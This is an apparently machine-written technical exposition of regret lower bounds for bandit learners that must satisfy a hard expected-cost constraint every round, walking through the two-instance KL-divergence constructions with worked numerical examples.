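# Regret lower bounds for learning algorithms that must stay safe in every round

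## Repeated play under a constraint that must hold in every round

A regret lower bound is a mathematical limit on how well any algorithm can do in a repeated decision problem. The bounds here apply to a learner that must keep an expected cost at or below a fixed threshold in every round, and that can learn which behaviour does so only from noisy experience. Because this learner cannot simply try an action to find out its cost, it learns more slowly and loses more than an unconstrained learner, and the theory measures how much more. The theory belongs to online learning, the branch of decision theory and statistics that studies repeated choices in an unfamiliar environment. Game theorists use it for a player who meets the same opponent over many rounds.

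The standard model is the multi-armed bandit, in which a player pulls the lever of one of several slot machines each round and learns only what that machine paid. The constrained version also assigns a cost to every pull. *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of a vehicle that must not crash while it learns to drive and a bidding agent that must not use up its budget. *Safe Learning in Tree-Form Sequential Decision Making* (Bernasconi, Cacciamani and colleagues, 2022) covers games in which a player wants to exploit an opponent's weaknesses and has to keep costs under a safety threshold while finding out what those weaknesses are.

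### The protocol

There are K actions and T rounds, and T is called the horizon. *Data-Dependent Regret Bounds for Constrained MABs* (Genalti, Stradi and colleagues, 2025) defines each round t as follows.

1. The learner picks a mixed strategy xₜ, which is a probability distribution over the actions.
2. An opponent, or nature, assigns every action a a loss ℓₜ(a) between 0 and 1. The opponent may react to everything that happened in earlier rounds.
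3. Nature draws a cost gₜ(a) between 0 and 1 for every action. The draws come from one fixed distribution, independently in each round, and the learner does not know the distribution.
4. The learner samples an action from xₜ, plays it, and observes the loss and cost of that action only. This is bandit feedback.

The average cost of action a under the unknown distribution is g(a). The expected cost of a strategy x is the weighted average g·x = Σ x(a)g(a), and x is safe if g·x ≤ α, where α is the threshold. A problem may have several constraints, each with its own costs and threshold, but one is enough for the lower bounds.

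If an opponent can choose both losses and costs arbitrarily, no algorithm can keep both regret and constraint violations small, so most papers assume that an opponent chooses the losses but the costs are random. Some papers also use a richer model, the Markov decision process (MDP), in which each round is an episode of several steps through changing states and a policy replaces the mixed strategy. An MDP with one decision per episode reduces to the protocol above.

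The constraint limits only the strategy's expected cost, so a safe strategy can still play actions whose average cost is above the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, a risky action has loss 0 and average cost 0.7, and a cautious action has loss 1 and average cost 0.3. Playing each with probability one half has expected cost 0.5, so the strategy is safe. The learner still plays the risky action in about half the rounds, and in any one of them the realised cost may be 1. Pacchiano, Bartlett and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints*, deliberately use this kind of constraint and point out that it is more relaxed than requiring every action to be safe. It suits costs that average out, such as energy or money, much better than a cost that stands for an irreversible accident.

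The same two actions show why regret needs some care. Regret is the learner's total loss minus that of the best fixed strategy that satisfies the constraint:

Regret = Σₜ ℓₜ·xₜ − min { Σₜ ℓₜ·x : g·x ≤ α }.

The comparator is the strategy that attains the minimum, chosen with hindsight about the losses and knowledge of the average costs. In the example, it mixes two actions equally and loses 0.5 per round, whereas the only safe single action loses 1 per round. Genalti and colleagues compare the learner with mixed strategies because a constrained problem may have no best action. A learner that ignored the constraint and always played the risky action would have regret of −T/2, so low regret means little unless the learner must also satisfy the constraint.

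The safety constraint can be soft or hard. A soft constraint may be broken in some rounds, provided that the total violation Σₜ max(0, g·xₜ − α) grows more slowly than T. Taking the maximum with zero stops safe rounds from cancelling unsafe ones. Stradi and colleagues illustrate this with driving, where avoiding a collision today does not repair yesterday's crash. Under a hard constraint, g·xₜ ≤ α must hold in every round. Because the learner works from noisy data, the whole run must be free of violations only with probability at least 1 − δ, for some small δ. An algorithm that meets this requirement is called always-safe.

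Two related problems have constraints on running totals. In a knapsack bandit, every action uses up part of a global budget, and in a conservative bandit, the learner's accumulated reward may not fall too far behind that of a reference policy. Pacchiano and colleagues observe that the actions open to the learner therefore depend on its history. A hard constraint applies to each round separately, so staying far below the limit for a thousand rounds does not allow the learner to exceed it in another.

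### The baseline and its two margins

A learner with no prior information about the costs cannot guarantee safety even in round one. Suppose there are two actions and a threshold of 0.5 on the expected cost. In instance A, action 1 costs 1 and action 2 costs 0.4. In instance B, the costs are swapped. Both instances contain a safe action, but the learner has no observations yet to distinguish them. Any opening strategy puts at least half of the probability on one of the actions, and in the instance where that action costs 1, the expected cost is at least 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7. Choosing the opening strategy at random does not help. Each strategy is unsafe in A or in B, so in at least one of these instances the learner breaks the constraint with probability at least one half.

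The literature therefore gives the learner a baseline, a strategy that it knows to be safe before play begins. In practice this is often a "do-nothing" option. Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, assume that the learner knows the baseline and an upper bound β on its expected cost, with β below α. The baseline margin is d = α − β. Since β is only an upper bound, the baseline's true expected cost may be lower. If the learner knows that the baseline is safe by some margin but not how large that margin is, it can play the baseline for a while and estimate the margin from the observed costs. Pacchiano and colleagues work out this variant.

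The Slater margin ρ is a property of the problem, and the learner does not know it. It is the largest amount by which any strategy's expected cost lies below the threshold:

ρ = α − min over x of g·x.

With one constraint this is simply the threshold minus the average cost of the cheapest action. (The name comes from Slater's condition in convex optimisation, which asks for a point that satisfies every constraint with room to spare.) Since the baseline is itself a strategy, ρ is never smaller than d. It can be much larger. For their lower bound Zuo and Stradi use instances with average costs of 1/2 − d, 1/2 and 1/2 − ρ against a threshold of 1/2. With d = 0.05 and ρ = 0.4 such an instance looks like this:

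| Action | Average cost | Distance below the threshold | Does the learner know the cost at the start? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.45 | 0.05 | Yes |
| Second action | 0.50 | 0 | No |
| Third action | 0.10 | 0.40 | No |

The third action would be a far better starting point than the baseline, but the learner has to discover this while staying safe. Some papers avoid this difficulty by assumption. In their main analysis, Genalti and colleagues assume the learner knows the strategy with the largest margin from the outset, so d and ρ are equal. The lower bound should distinguish the two, because a lack of initial information and a lack of slack in the problem increase regret by different amounts.

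### How much a safe learner may explore

The baseline margin limits how often the learner may try something new. Suppose that the baseline's expected cost is α − d and that, for all the learner knows, an untested action may cost 1. If the learner plays the untested action with probability p and the baseline otherwise, the expected cost in the worst case is

(1 − p)(α − d) + p.

This stays at or below α only if p(1 − α + d) ≤ d, which gives

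p ≤ d / (1 − α + d).

We call the right-hand side the exploration allowance. With α = 0.5 and d = 0.05, it is 0.05/0.55 = 1/11, so the learner sees the untested action once in eleven rounds on average. If several actions are untested, they share the 1/11. With d = 0.025, the allowance drops to 1/21. If the learner had known about the third action in the table and used it as the baseline, the allowance would have been 0.4/0.9 = 4/9.

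The learner plays the baseline in the remaining rounds, and the baseline may be poor. If the baseline has loss 1 while the untested action has loss 0 and is in fact safe, a learner that uses its full allowance still incurs regret of 10/11 per round relative to the comparator.

The learner may explore more often as it gathers data. Once the data rule out an average cost above w, w replaces 1 as the worst case in the calculation, and the limit on the probability of exploring becomes d/(w − α + d), as long as w exceeds α. The algorithms of Zuo and Stradi mix their strategies by this rule, and when a problem has one decision per round, their probability of exploring never falls below d.

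How fast w falls depends on the noise. With one constraint, Genalti and colleagues bound the error of an action's average cost after N observations by √(4 ln(TK/δ)/N), simultaneously for all actions and rounds with probability at least 1 − δ. For K = 3 actions, T = 100,000 rounds and δ = 0.05, the bound after 1,000 observations is about 0.25. If those observations average 0.4, w is 0.65 and the allowance rises from 1/11 to 1/4. Collecting the 1,000 observations may take the learner up to about 11,000 rounds.

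When d is zero, so is the allowance. The baseline then lies exactly on the threshold, so the learner cannot try any action that might be worse and never gathers the evidence it needs to move away from the baseline. Bernasconi and colleagues prove that without a known strictly safe strategy, the regret of an always-safe algorithm is in general linear in T, meaning that its average loss per round never approaches the comparator's. *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (2024) shows more generally that if playing inside the initially safe set can never certify an action outside it, and the best action inside is worse than the optimum by c*, then any always-safe algorithm has regret of at least T·c*.

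### What a lower bound asserts

An instance is one complete specification of the losses and the cost distribution. An upper bound guarantees that some algorithm's regret stays below a given figure on every instance. A lower bound means that every algorithm in a given class has regret above some figure on at least one instance, which may differ from one algorithm to another.

A regret lower bound is a worst-case statement that every algorithm has high regret on at least one instance. No interesting bound holds for every algorithm on every instance. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) notes that an algorithm that always plays arm 1 trivially has zero regret when arm 1 is the best, though it has positive regret when another arm is better. A given algorithm may therefore still do well on most of the problems it is used on.

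Under a hard constraint, a regret lower bound depends on the class of algorithms as well as the instance. The main theorem of Zuo and Stradi covers any algorithm that, on every instance with baseline margin d and Slater margin ρ, satisfies the constraint in all T rounds with probability at least 1 − δ. For each such algorithm, there is an instance with three actions, one constraint and the same two margins on which, with probability at least 3/4 − 2δ, the regret is at least a constant times (√T/ρ + 1/(dρ)). The theorem assumes 0 < d ≤ ρ ≤ 1/8, δ ≤ 1/16 and T ≥ 1/(dρ).

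The theorem depends largely on requiring safety on every instance. An algorithm with one instance's optimal strategy built in could play it from the first round and have no regret on that instance. But it would violate the constraint immediately on another instance where that strategy is unsafe, so it is not in the class the theorem covers. An always-safe algorithm therefore has to play cautiously on a harmless instance until it can rule out the dangerous ones.

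### Telling two instances apart

To quantify that remark, we need to know how long the learner will remain uncertain. In the simplest case, an observer sees n tosses of a coin whose probability of heads is either 1/2 or 1/2 + ε, and must decide which it is.

The usual tool is relative entropy, also called Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, which measures how well observations tell two probability distributions apart. For distributions p and q over the same outcomes it is

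KL(p, q) = Σ p(x) ln( p(x)/q(x) ).

The logarithm compares how likely outcome x is under p and under q, and the sum averages this evidence over outcomes that p generates. Relative entropy is never negative and is zero only when the distributions coincide. It is not symmetric in p and q, which is harmless here. Two of its properties do the work. For independent observations it adds up, so n tosses carry n times the relative entropy of a single toss. And Pinsker's inequality converts it into a statement about probabilities: for any event A,

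2(p(A) − q(A))² ≤ KL(p, q).

If the relative entropy between two distributions is small, every event has nearly the same probability under both, including any action an observer or an algorithm might take in response to the data.

*Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) bounds the relative entropy for a single toss of two coins with heads probabilities r and s by (r − s)²/(s(1 − s)). This bound is 4ε² when r = 1/2 + ε and s = 1/2. After n tosses the relative entropy is at most 4nε², so by Pinsker's inequality the probability of any event differs between the two coins by at most ε√(2n).

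To be right with probability 0.99 whichever coin it is, the observer must answer "biased" with probability at least 0.99 when the coin is biased and at most 0.01 when it is fair, a difference of at least 0.98. So ε√(2n) ≥ 0.98, and n is at least about 0.48/ε². For ε = 0.05, that means at least 193 tosses. This bound holds for every decision rule, because the calculation doesn't depend on how the observer decides. Hoeffding's inequality (a standard bound on how far an average strays from its mean) shows that about 3,700 tosses suffice if the observer checks whether the share of heads exceeds 0.525. The constants are far apart, but both counts scale as 1/ε², so halving the bias quadruples the number of tosses.

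The step from coins to regret uses two instances, described here without the constraint. Each has two actions whose losses are coin flips. In instance A, action 1 has average loss 1/2 and action 2 has average loss 1/2 + ε. In instance B, these averages are swapped. Whichever action the learner plays, one round contributes at most 8ε² to the relative entropy between the instances (for ε up to about 0.35), so with ε = 1/(8√T) the whole run contributes at most 1/8. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any event then differs by at most 1/4 between the instances. In each round, the probability of playing action 2 in A plus the probability of playing action 1 in B is therefore at least 3/4. Each of these wrong choices adds ε to the expected regret. Over T rounds the two expected regrets add up to at least (3/4)εT, so one of them is at least (3/8)εT = 3√T/64.

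A larger gap ε adds more regret per error, but the learner detects it sooner. A smaller gap would take more than T rounds to detect, but the errors would add almost no regret. Setting ε to 1/√T balances these effects, which is where the √T in many regret bounds comes from. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* extends this argument to K actions and obtains a bound of order √(KT).

Under a hard constraint, the losses in the two instances can be identical and known, and only the cost distributions of one or two actions need to differ. In the dangerous instance, safety forces the learner to avoid a low-loss action to some definite extent, with probability at least 1 − δ. If the relative entropy between the distributions of the record of play in the two instances is at most 1/8, the learner avoids the action to the same extent in the harmless instance with probability at least 3/4 − δ. The action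 is safe there, so avoiding it adds regret.

Only actions whose costs differ between the instances contribute to the relative entropy between the records, and each contributes its expected number of plays times the relative entropy of one observed cost. The safety constraint therefore slows learning by limiting how often the learner can play these actions. Suppose an action's cost is a coin flip with mean 0.5 in the harmless instance and 0.55 in the dangerous one, and the baseline cost is a known constant. Telling the instances apart with 99 per cent reliability takes at least 193 observations of the action, as with the coin. A learner with α = 0.5 and d = 0.05 that plays the action with its initial allowance of 1/11 needs more than 2,100 rounds to collect them. The allowance rises as the higher costs become implausible, but it cannot exceed 0.05/0.10 = 1/2 while 0.55 remains possible and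 the learner has only the baseline to mix with. The learner therefore needs between two and eleven times as many rounds as an unconstrained learner would, and the delay lengthens as d shrinks.

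## The part of the regret that grows with the horizon

The lower bound of Zuo and Stradi has two terms, √T/ρ and 1/(dρ), and each has its own pair of instances. Only √T/ρ grows with the number of rounds. The learner can play the doubtful action in almost every round and still lack the evidence to drop a small precaution, and the precaution adds a little regret each time. This term therefore has little to do with the slow exploration described above.

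### Two instances that differ in one average cost

There are three actions, one constraint and a threshold of 1/2. The losses are the same in every round. The baseline's cost is a constant, and the costs of the other two actions are independent coin flips with these averages:

| Action | Loss | Average cost in the harmless instance | Average cost in the dangerous instance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1/2 | 1/2 − d | 1/2 − d |
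| Zero-loss action | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 + ε |
| Low-cost action | 1/2 | 1/2 − ρ | 1/2 − ρ |

The excess ε is 1/(8√T). The running example uses T = 10,000, ρ = 0.1 and d = 0.05, which gives ε = 0.00125. The zero-loss action then has an average cost of 0.5 in the harmless instance and 0.50125 in the dangerous one. Both instances have baseline margin d and Slater margin ρ, so an algorithm covered by the theorem must be safe in both.

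In the harmless instance no action has an average cost above the threshold. Every strategy is therefore safe and the constraint rules nothing out. The best strategy is to play the zero-loss action all the time, which gives a total loss of zero. Write sₜ for the probability that the learner puts on the baseline and the low-cost action together in round t. Each of these actions has loss 1/2, so in the harmless instance

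Regret = ½ Σₜ sₜ.

A learner that knew the losses and faced no constraint would set sₜ to zero and have no regret. So if the learner knows the losses, any regret must come from uncertainty about a constraint.

### The precaution that safety requires

In the dangerous instance, playing the zero-loss action all the time exceeds the threshold by ε in every round. The learner has to offset the excess by mixing in actions that cost less. Suppose that in some round it plays the baseline with probability b and the low-cost action with probability c, so that s = b + c. The expected cost then differs from the threshold by

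(1 − s)ε − bd − cρ.

Since d ≤ ρ, the slack bd + cρ is at most sρ. The difference is therefore at least (1 − s)ε − sρ = ε − (ε + ρ)s, and the strategy can be safe only if

s ≥ ε/(ε + ρ).

In the example this is 0.00125/0.10125 = 1/81, or about 1.2 per cent. A learner that mixed in only the baseline would need more, 0.00125/0.05125 = 1/41, because the baseline provides half as much slack per unit of probability.

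This requirement applies in every round, so an always-safe learner must take a total precaution Σₜ sₜ of at least Tε/(ε + ρ), which is about 123 in the example. The algorithm satisfies the constraint in all T rounds with probability at least 1 − δ, so in the dangerous instance its total precaution reaches this level with at least that probability.

The precaution causes no regret in the dangerous instance, because the comparator also has to be safe there. The best safe strategy gives exactly 1/81 of its probability to the low-cost action. The precaution causes regret only if the learner takes it when it is unnecessary.

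### The same precaution in the harmless instance

The next step is to show that the learner can't tell where it is. Consider the full record of play: every strategy, every sampled action and every observed cost. Only the zero-loss action's cost differs between the instances, so only observations of that cost add to the relative entropy between the two records, at most 4ε² each. The learner makes at most T such observations, so the total is at most

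4Tε² = 4T/(64T) = 1/16.

By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any event differs between the two instances by at most √(1/32), or about 0.18. Zuo and Stradi round this up to 1/4. Whether the total precaution reaches Tε/(ε + ρ) depends only on the strategies in the record, so the bound applies. The total reaches this level with probability at least 1 − δ in the dangerous instance, and therefore with probability at least 3/4 − δ in the harmless one.

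When the event occurs, the regret in the harmless instance is at least half the total precaution:

Regret ≥ Tε/(2(ε + ρ)) ≥ Tε/(4ρ) = √T/(32ρ).

The middle step replaces ε + ρ with 2ρ to simplify the formula. In the example, this cuts the bound nearly in half, from 10,000/162, or about 62 units of regret, to 100/3.2, or about 31. Since the theorem's conditions keep ε at or below ρ/8, the step could have used 9ρ/8 instead, which gives √T/(18ρ), or about 56.

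The theorem allows δ up to 1/16, so the probability of this much regret is at least 11/16. Regret can't be negative in the harmless instance, so this also bounds expected regret from below. In the example, expected regret is at least 11/16 of 62, or about 42.

The figure of 62 can't be raised for this pair of instances. A learner that knew it was in one of the two, but not which, could play the zero-loss action with probability 80/81 and the low-cost action with probability 1/81 in every round. It would be safe in both instances, with zero regret in the dangerous one and regret of 62 in the harmless one.

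The theorem assumes that the horizon T is at least 1/(dρ). Since d ≤ ρ, this implies T ≥ 1/ρ², which is why ε is at most ρ/8. Some restriction of this sort is unavoidable because losses lie between 0 and 1, so regret can't exceed T, whereas √T/ρ is larger than T whenever T is below 1/ρ². In the example, 1/ρ² is 100 rounds, and the horizon is much longer.

### How the size of the excess was chosen

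The proof would also work with other values of ε, but the result would be weaker or hold with lower probability. The figures below are for T = 10,000 and ρ = 0.1, with δ treated as negligible. The last column gives the regret in the harmless instance when the learner takes the full precaution.

| ε | Relative entropy, at most | Probability of the full precaution in the harmless instance, at least | Regret |
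|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000625 | 1/64 | 0.91 | 31 |
| 0.00125 | 1/16 | 0.82 | 62 |
| 0.0025 | 1/4 | 0.65 | 122 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 0.29 | 238 |
| 0.01 | 4 | no guarantee | 455 |

As with the two coins, a larger excess raises the regret but is easier to detect. By the last row, the inequality no longer guarantees anything, and a learner may be able to recognise the harmless instance and stop being cautious. Any fixed multiple of 1/√T that keeps the relative entropy well below 1 would give a bound of the same order. Zuo and Stradi choose a small multiple, which weakens their regret bound by a constant factor but keeps the probability well above what the proof needs.

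Their ε is far too small for a learner to detect within the game. Detecting it with 99 per cent reliability takes at least 0.48/ε² observations, by the earlier calculation for coins. For ε = 0.00125 this is about 307,000, or about 31 times the length of the game. Lengthening the game doesn't help, because ε shrinks as the horizon grows and the ratio stays at 31.

### Why √T and 1/ρ multiply

In the unconstrained example, mistaking one action for another whose loss was ε lower added ε to the regret in each round. Here, an uncertainty of ε about an average cost affects the loss only through the constraint. The learner needs about ε of slack to offset a possible excess of ε. Each unit of probability on the low-cost action provides ρ of slack, so the learner must move about ε/ρ of its probability to that action. Each unit moved adds 1/2 to the loss, so the regret per round is about ε/(2ρ).

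With a margin of ρ = 0.1, an uncertainty of ε = 0.001 in the cost causes a loss of about 0.005 per round. The learner can resolve uncertainties larger than order 1/√T, so we take ε to be of that order. Over T rounds, the loss is then of order T × (1/√T) × (1/ρ) = √T/ρ. The factor 1/ρ multiplies √T instead of being added to it because it scales the loss in every round.

The same product appears if we follow a cautious learner round by round. After t rounds, its estimate of the zero-loss action's average cost is accurate to within roughly 1/√t. If it guards against the upper end of that range, its precaution in the next round is about 1/(ρ√t). The sum of 1/√t over T rounds is about 2√T, so the total is again of order √T/ρ.

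In the unsimplified bound with ρ = 0.1, raising the horizon T from 10,000 to 1,000,000 rounds increases the regret from 62 to 624. The average regret per round drops to a tenth, so the learner approaches the comparator, but slowly. Keeping T at 10,000 and halving ρ to 0.05 raises the regret from 62 to 122. At ρ = 0.01, the smallest margin the theorem allows for this horizon, the learner must give one ninth of its probability to the worse actions, and the regret is about 556.

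A practical algorithm would do much worse than these figures. After 10,000 observations, the error bound that Genalti and colleagues use for average costs is still about 0.073 (again with three actions and δ = 0.05), nearly sixty times ε. Suppose a learner relies on this bound, has seen an average cost of exactly 0.5 for the zero-loss action, and already knows the cost of the low-cost action. At the end of the run, it must still play the low-cost action with probability 0.42, compared with 1/81 in the proof. The lower bound gives the right growth rate, but 62 shouldn't be read as a forecast.

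The result is stronger than an ordinary worst-case bound in one respect. In this proof, every always-safe algorithm incurs its regret on the same harmless instance, which stays fixed as T increases while the dangerous instance moves closer to it. The hard constraint therefore makes regret of order √T/ρ unavoidable on a single fixed instance, whereas in an unconstrained bandit with fixed average losses, standard algorithms keep the regret on any one instance to the order of log T.

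This part of the regret grows with the horizon because the optimal action's cost lies exactly on the threshold of 1/2, so its safety gap Δ is zero. However long the learner plays, it can't rule out every unsafe cost just above 1/2. If the zero-loss action had a cost of 0.45 instead, the learner would only need to distinguish 0.45 from costs above 1/2, and a fixed number of observations would be enough to do this with any given reliability. This particular argument would then fail for long horizons.

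### Why the baseline margin drops out

The proof uses d only through the inequality d ≤ ρ. Setting d to 0.01 instead of 0.05 in the example would leave the required precaution at 1/81 and the regret at 62. This may seem odd, since the learner starts with the baseline and has no information about the low-cost action.

However, the bound would still hold if the learner were told the low-cost action's exact average cost at the start. That action has the same cost distribution in both instances, so the relative entropy would not change. The learner would know from round one that it has a source of slack ρ, but it would still have to use it. The √T/ρ term would also remain if the learner saw the costs of all three actions after every round. The extra observations of the baseline and the low-cost action are equally likely in both instances, and the limit of 1/16 already includes T observations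 of the zero-loss action.

If a learner never discovered the low-cost action, the part of its regret that grows with the horizon would depend on d. It could mix in only the baseline, so the precaution would be 1/41 and the regret in the harmless instance would be about 122, or about 556 with d = 0.01. But the learner needs to mix in the baseline only until it has established that the low-cost action is safe by a good margin. That search adds a separate term, 1/(dρ), which doesn't grow with the horizon.

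When d is much smaller than ρ, no choice of losses can make this pair of cost distributions produce a term of order √T/d, even if the low-cost action is so unattractive that the learner prefers the baseline as its source of slack. A loss can't exceed 1, so a learner that knows the low-cost action can guard against the excess by adding at most ε/(ε + ρ) to its loss per round, regardless of the baseline. In the running example, that adds at most 123 units over the whole run. Zuo and Stradi also give an algorithm whose leading term is of order √T/ρ up to logarithmic factors, so no other construction could produce such a √T/d term for long horizons either.

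### The earlier bound, which allows some violations

Stradi and colleagues had already proved a lower bound of order √T/ρ for a larger class of algorithms. The bound holds with constant probability in the harmless instance for any algorithm whose total violation in the dangerous instance is o(√T), meaning that it becomes negligible compared with √T as the horizon grows. The algorithm does not have to be safe in every round.

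Their instances have two actions and a threshold of 1/2. They use rewards instead of losses, which doesn't affect the argument. One action has reward 1/2 and an average cost of 1/2 or 1/2 + ε, depending on the instance. The other has reward 0 and an average cost of 1/2 − ρ in both instances. These are the zero-loss and low-cost actions from before, but there is no separate baseline.

To see why a few violations don't rescue the learner, return to the precaution. A strategy that gives probability s to the low-cost action exceeds the threshold by ε − (ε + ρ)s in the dangerous instance, if this is positive. Let V be the total violation over the run. Adding up the rounds gives

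Σₜ sₜ ≥ (Tε − V)/(ε + ρ).

Setting V = 0 gives the earlier requirement. A learner that takes no precaution has violation V = Tε, which is of order √T because ε is of order 1/√T. If a learner's violation grows more slowly than √T, the share of the precaution it can skip shrinks to zero as T grows, and it still takes the rest on the harmless instance, as before. In the running example, Tε is 12.5, and each unit of violation allowed lowers the required regret by about 4.9 units.

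Stradi and colleagues choose a larger excess, ε = √2/(4√T), which is about 0.0035 for T = 10,000. They use part of the bound to account for the violations, which leaves regret of at least √(2T)/(32ρ), or about 44 for ρ = 0.1 and the same T. They state that this holds with probability 3/4 minus a multiple of δ.

The proof has a small error in its constants. It bounds the relative entropy between the two records by ε²T, but one observation of a coin with bias ε contributes about 2ε², so the total can reach about 2ε²T. With the stated ε, Pinsker's inequality then allows a difference in probability of about 0.35 instead of 0.25, and 3/4 becomes roughly 0.65. Dividing ε by √2 would keep the 3/4 but lower the regret bound by about the same factor. The bound is of order √T/ρ in either case.

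This bound still applies when the learner commits some violations, so it also covers learners that start without any baseline. Stradi and colleagues design such a learner. It violates the constraint while it searches for a strictly safe policy, but its total violation is bounded independently of the horizon, up to logarithmic factors. Its regret must still include the factor 1/ρ. Genalti and colleagues later proved a bound that depends on the sequence of losses and is also of order √T/ρ in the worst case.

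The two-action construction leaves out the learner's starting point. In those instances, a learner with a known safe action would naturally begin with the low-cost one, so d would equal ρ. Zuo and Stradi add the baseline as a third action, which lets them set d to any value up to ρ, and show that the √T/ρ term remains. Their result covers a narrower class of algorithms, those that avoid violations altogether. The third action does not increase the √T term, so a different pair of instances is needed to show the extra regret from starting with a poor baseline.

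## The fixed cost of a small starting margin

A learner that starts with a poor baseline must first find a better one. For this part of the bound, Zuo and Stradi use a pair of instances with two zero-loss actions. One is safe, the other is not, and the learner doesn't know which is which. Until it finds out, it must choose strategies that would be safe in either case. Those strategies consist almost entirely of the baseline, which here is the worst action in the game.

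### Two actions that exchange costs

The set-up is the same as in the √T/ρ proof, with a threshold of 1/2, but the losses and average costs are now these:

| Action | Loss | Average cost in instance A | Average cost in instance B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 | 1/2 − d | 1/2 − d |
| Action 1 | 0 | 1/2 − ρ | 1/2 + 2ρ |
| Action 2 | 0 | 1/2 + 2ρ | 1/2 − ρ |

The construction requires d ≤ ρ/4. The running example now uses d = 0.0001 and ρ = 0.01, so the baseline has a cost of 0.4999, and the safe and unsafe actions have average costs of 0.49 and 0.52.

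In either instance the comparator plays the safe zero-loss action in every round and loses nothing. Write pₜ for the total probability that the learner gives to actions 1 and 2 in round t. Only the baseline has a loss, so in both instances

Regret = Σₜ (1 − pₜ).

In the √T/ρ proof, the two possible costs were so close that the learner could never tell which was right. Here they differ by 3ρ however long the game is. The learner incurs regret only until it finds out which is right, and can then play the safe action for the rest of the game.

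A rough count gives the size of the bound. It takes on the order of 1/ρ² tosses to tell apart two coins whose averages differ by a few multiples of ρ. The learner sees a toss only when it plays action 1 or 2, and safety allows about one such play every ρ/d rounds. The search therefore takes on the order of (1/ρ²) × (ρ/d) = 1/(dρ) rounds. The learner plays the baseline in nearly all of these rounds and loses 1 each time.

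### How often the learner can look

Take a strategy that gives actions 1 and 2 a total probability of p, and add up its expected costs in the two instances. The baseline contributes (1 − p)(1/2 − d) to each. Each unit of probability on action 1 or action 2 contributes 1/2 − ρ in one instance and 1/2 + 2ρ in the other. The sum is

(1 − p)(1 − 2d) + p(1 + ρ) = 1 − 2d + (ρ + 2d)p.

If the strategy is safe in both instances, the sum is at most 1, which gives

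p ≤ 2d/(ρ + 2d).

In the example this is 0.0002/0.0102 = 1/51, or just under 2 per cent.

The learner reaches this limit only by dividing p equally between the two actions, because the lower-cost action then offsets part of the other's excess. If it tested action 1 alone, the limit would be d/(d + 2ρ), or 1/201. Both limits are much larger than the initial exploration allowance d/(1 − α + d), which is about 1/5,000 here because it is calculated as if an untested action could have a cost of 1. The lower bound thus applies even to a learner that knows both instances exactly and is unsure only which of them it faces.

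The unsafe action's excess of 2ρ is a compromise. With an excess of only ρ, an equal mix of actions 1 and 2 would have a cost of exactly 1/2 in both instances, so the learner could drop the baseline in round one. With a very large excess, the learner would need few enough observations to end the search sooner. For an excess of kρ, with d much smaller than ρ and both small, the relative entropy the learner can gather per round is proportional to (k + 1)²/(k − 1). This ratio equals 9 at k = 2 and has its minimum of 8 at k = 3, so 2ρ is close to the best choice.

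### Why the comparison stops early

The √T/ρ proof compares complete records of play. That comparison would be circular here, because the learner lacks evidence as long as it explores rarely, which it has to do only while it lacks evidence. In instance A, an algorithm may eventually conclude that it is in A and play action 1, which is safe there, in every round from then on. Each of those rounds yields an observation, so the complete record may make the instances easy to tell apart.

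Zuo and Stradi avoid this circularity with a stopping time, a random round that depends only on what has happened so far. They stop the record when the learner first selects a strategy that is unsafe in A or B, or at round n = ⌈1/(768dρ)⌉ if that hasn't happened by then. The shortened record includes the strategy selected in the stopping round, but no action or cost from that round. Every cost in the record therefore comes from a strategy that was safe in both instances, so the limit on p applies throughout.

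The proof then takes four steps.

1. One observation of action 1 or 2 adds at most 48ρ² to the relative entropy between the shortened records. This follows from the earlier bound (r − s)²/(s(1 − s)) for two coins, because the averages differ by 3ρ and s(1 − s) is at least 3/16 when ρ ≤ 1/8.
2. At most n − 1 rounds precede the stopping round, and in each of them p is below 2d/ρ. The total relative entropy is therefore at most 96(n − 1)dρ, which is less than 1/8.
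3. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any event in the shortened record differs between A and B by at most 1/4.
4. In B, the algorithm selects a strategy that is unsafe in B with probability at most δ. In A, it therefore does so at the stopping round with probability at most δ + 1/4. It selects a strategy that is unsafe in A with probability at most δ.

In instance A, then, all n strategies are safe in both instances with probability at least 3/4 − 2δ. Since d ≤ ρ/4 makes p at most 1/3, the regret in that case is at least

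2n/3 ≥ 1/(1152dρ).

The stopping time matters for the second step. In the example, a learner that played actions 1 and 2 in all n = 1,303 rounds could accumulate up to 6.25 of relative entropy, by the same estimate of 48ρ² per observation. Pinsker's inequality would then give no useful limit.

The two instances are mirror images, so the same bound holds in B, and every always-safe algorithm incurs this regret in both.

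### How small the constants are

In the example, the learner spends 1,303 rounds playing the baseline with probability at least 50/51, so it expects to see actions 1 and 2 only about 26 times. The formula 1/(1152dρ) gives a regret of at least 868. Using the actual limit of 1/51 instead of 1/3 raises this bound to about 1,277. The theorem assumes a horizon of at least 1/(dρ), or one million rounds, so a regret of 868 is less than 0.1% of the number of rounds.

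Much of the gap between 868 and 1/(dρ) = 1,000,000 comes from convenient rounding in the proof. For coins with averages of 0.49 and 0.52, the relative entropy is about 0.0018 per observation, while the proof uses an upper bound of 0.0048. With the exact value, the same argument covers about 3,500 rounds.

Pinsker's inequality is also loose when δ is small. If an event has probability at most δ = 0.01 in B and at least 1/2 in A, the relative entropy must be at least ½ ln(1/(4δ)), or about 1.61. Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett use this inequality for a related bound in *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints* (2024). Reaching 1.61 takes about 890 observations, or more than 45,000 rounds at one observation every 51 rounds. The regret in A is then above 44,000 with probability at least 0.49. These refinements are not in Zuo and Stradi's paper, but they follow from the same construction.

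### Learning what is safe when sampling is free

The factor 1/ρ² in the count does not come from requiring safety during play. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, study a learner that may sample any state and action, with no safety requirement while sampling. It must then, with probability at least 2/3 on every problem in their class, return a single policy that is exactly safe and nearly optimal.

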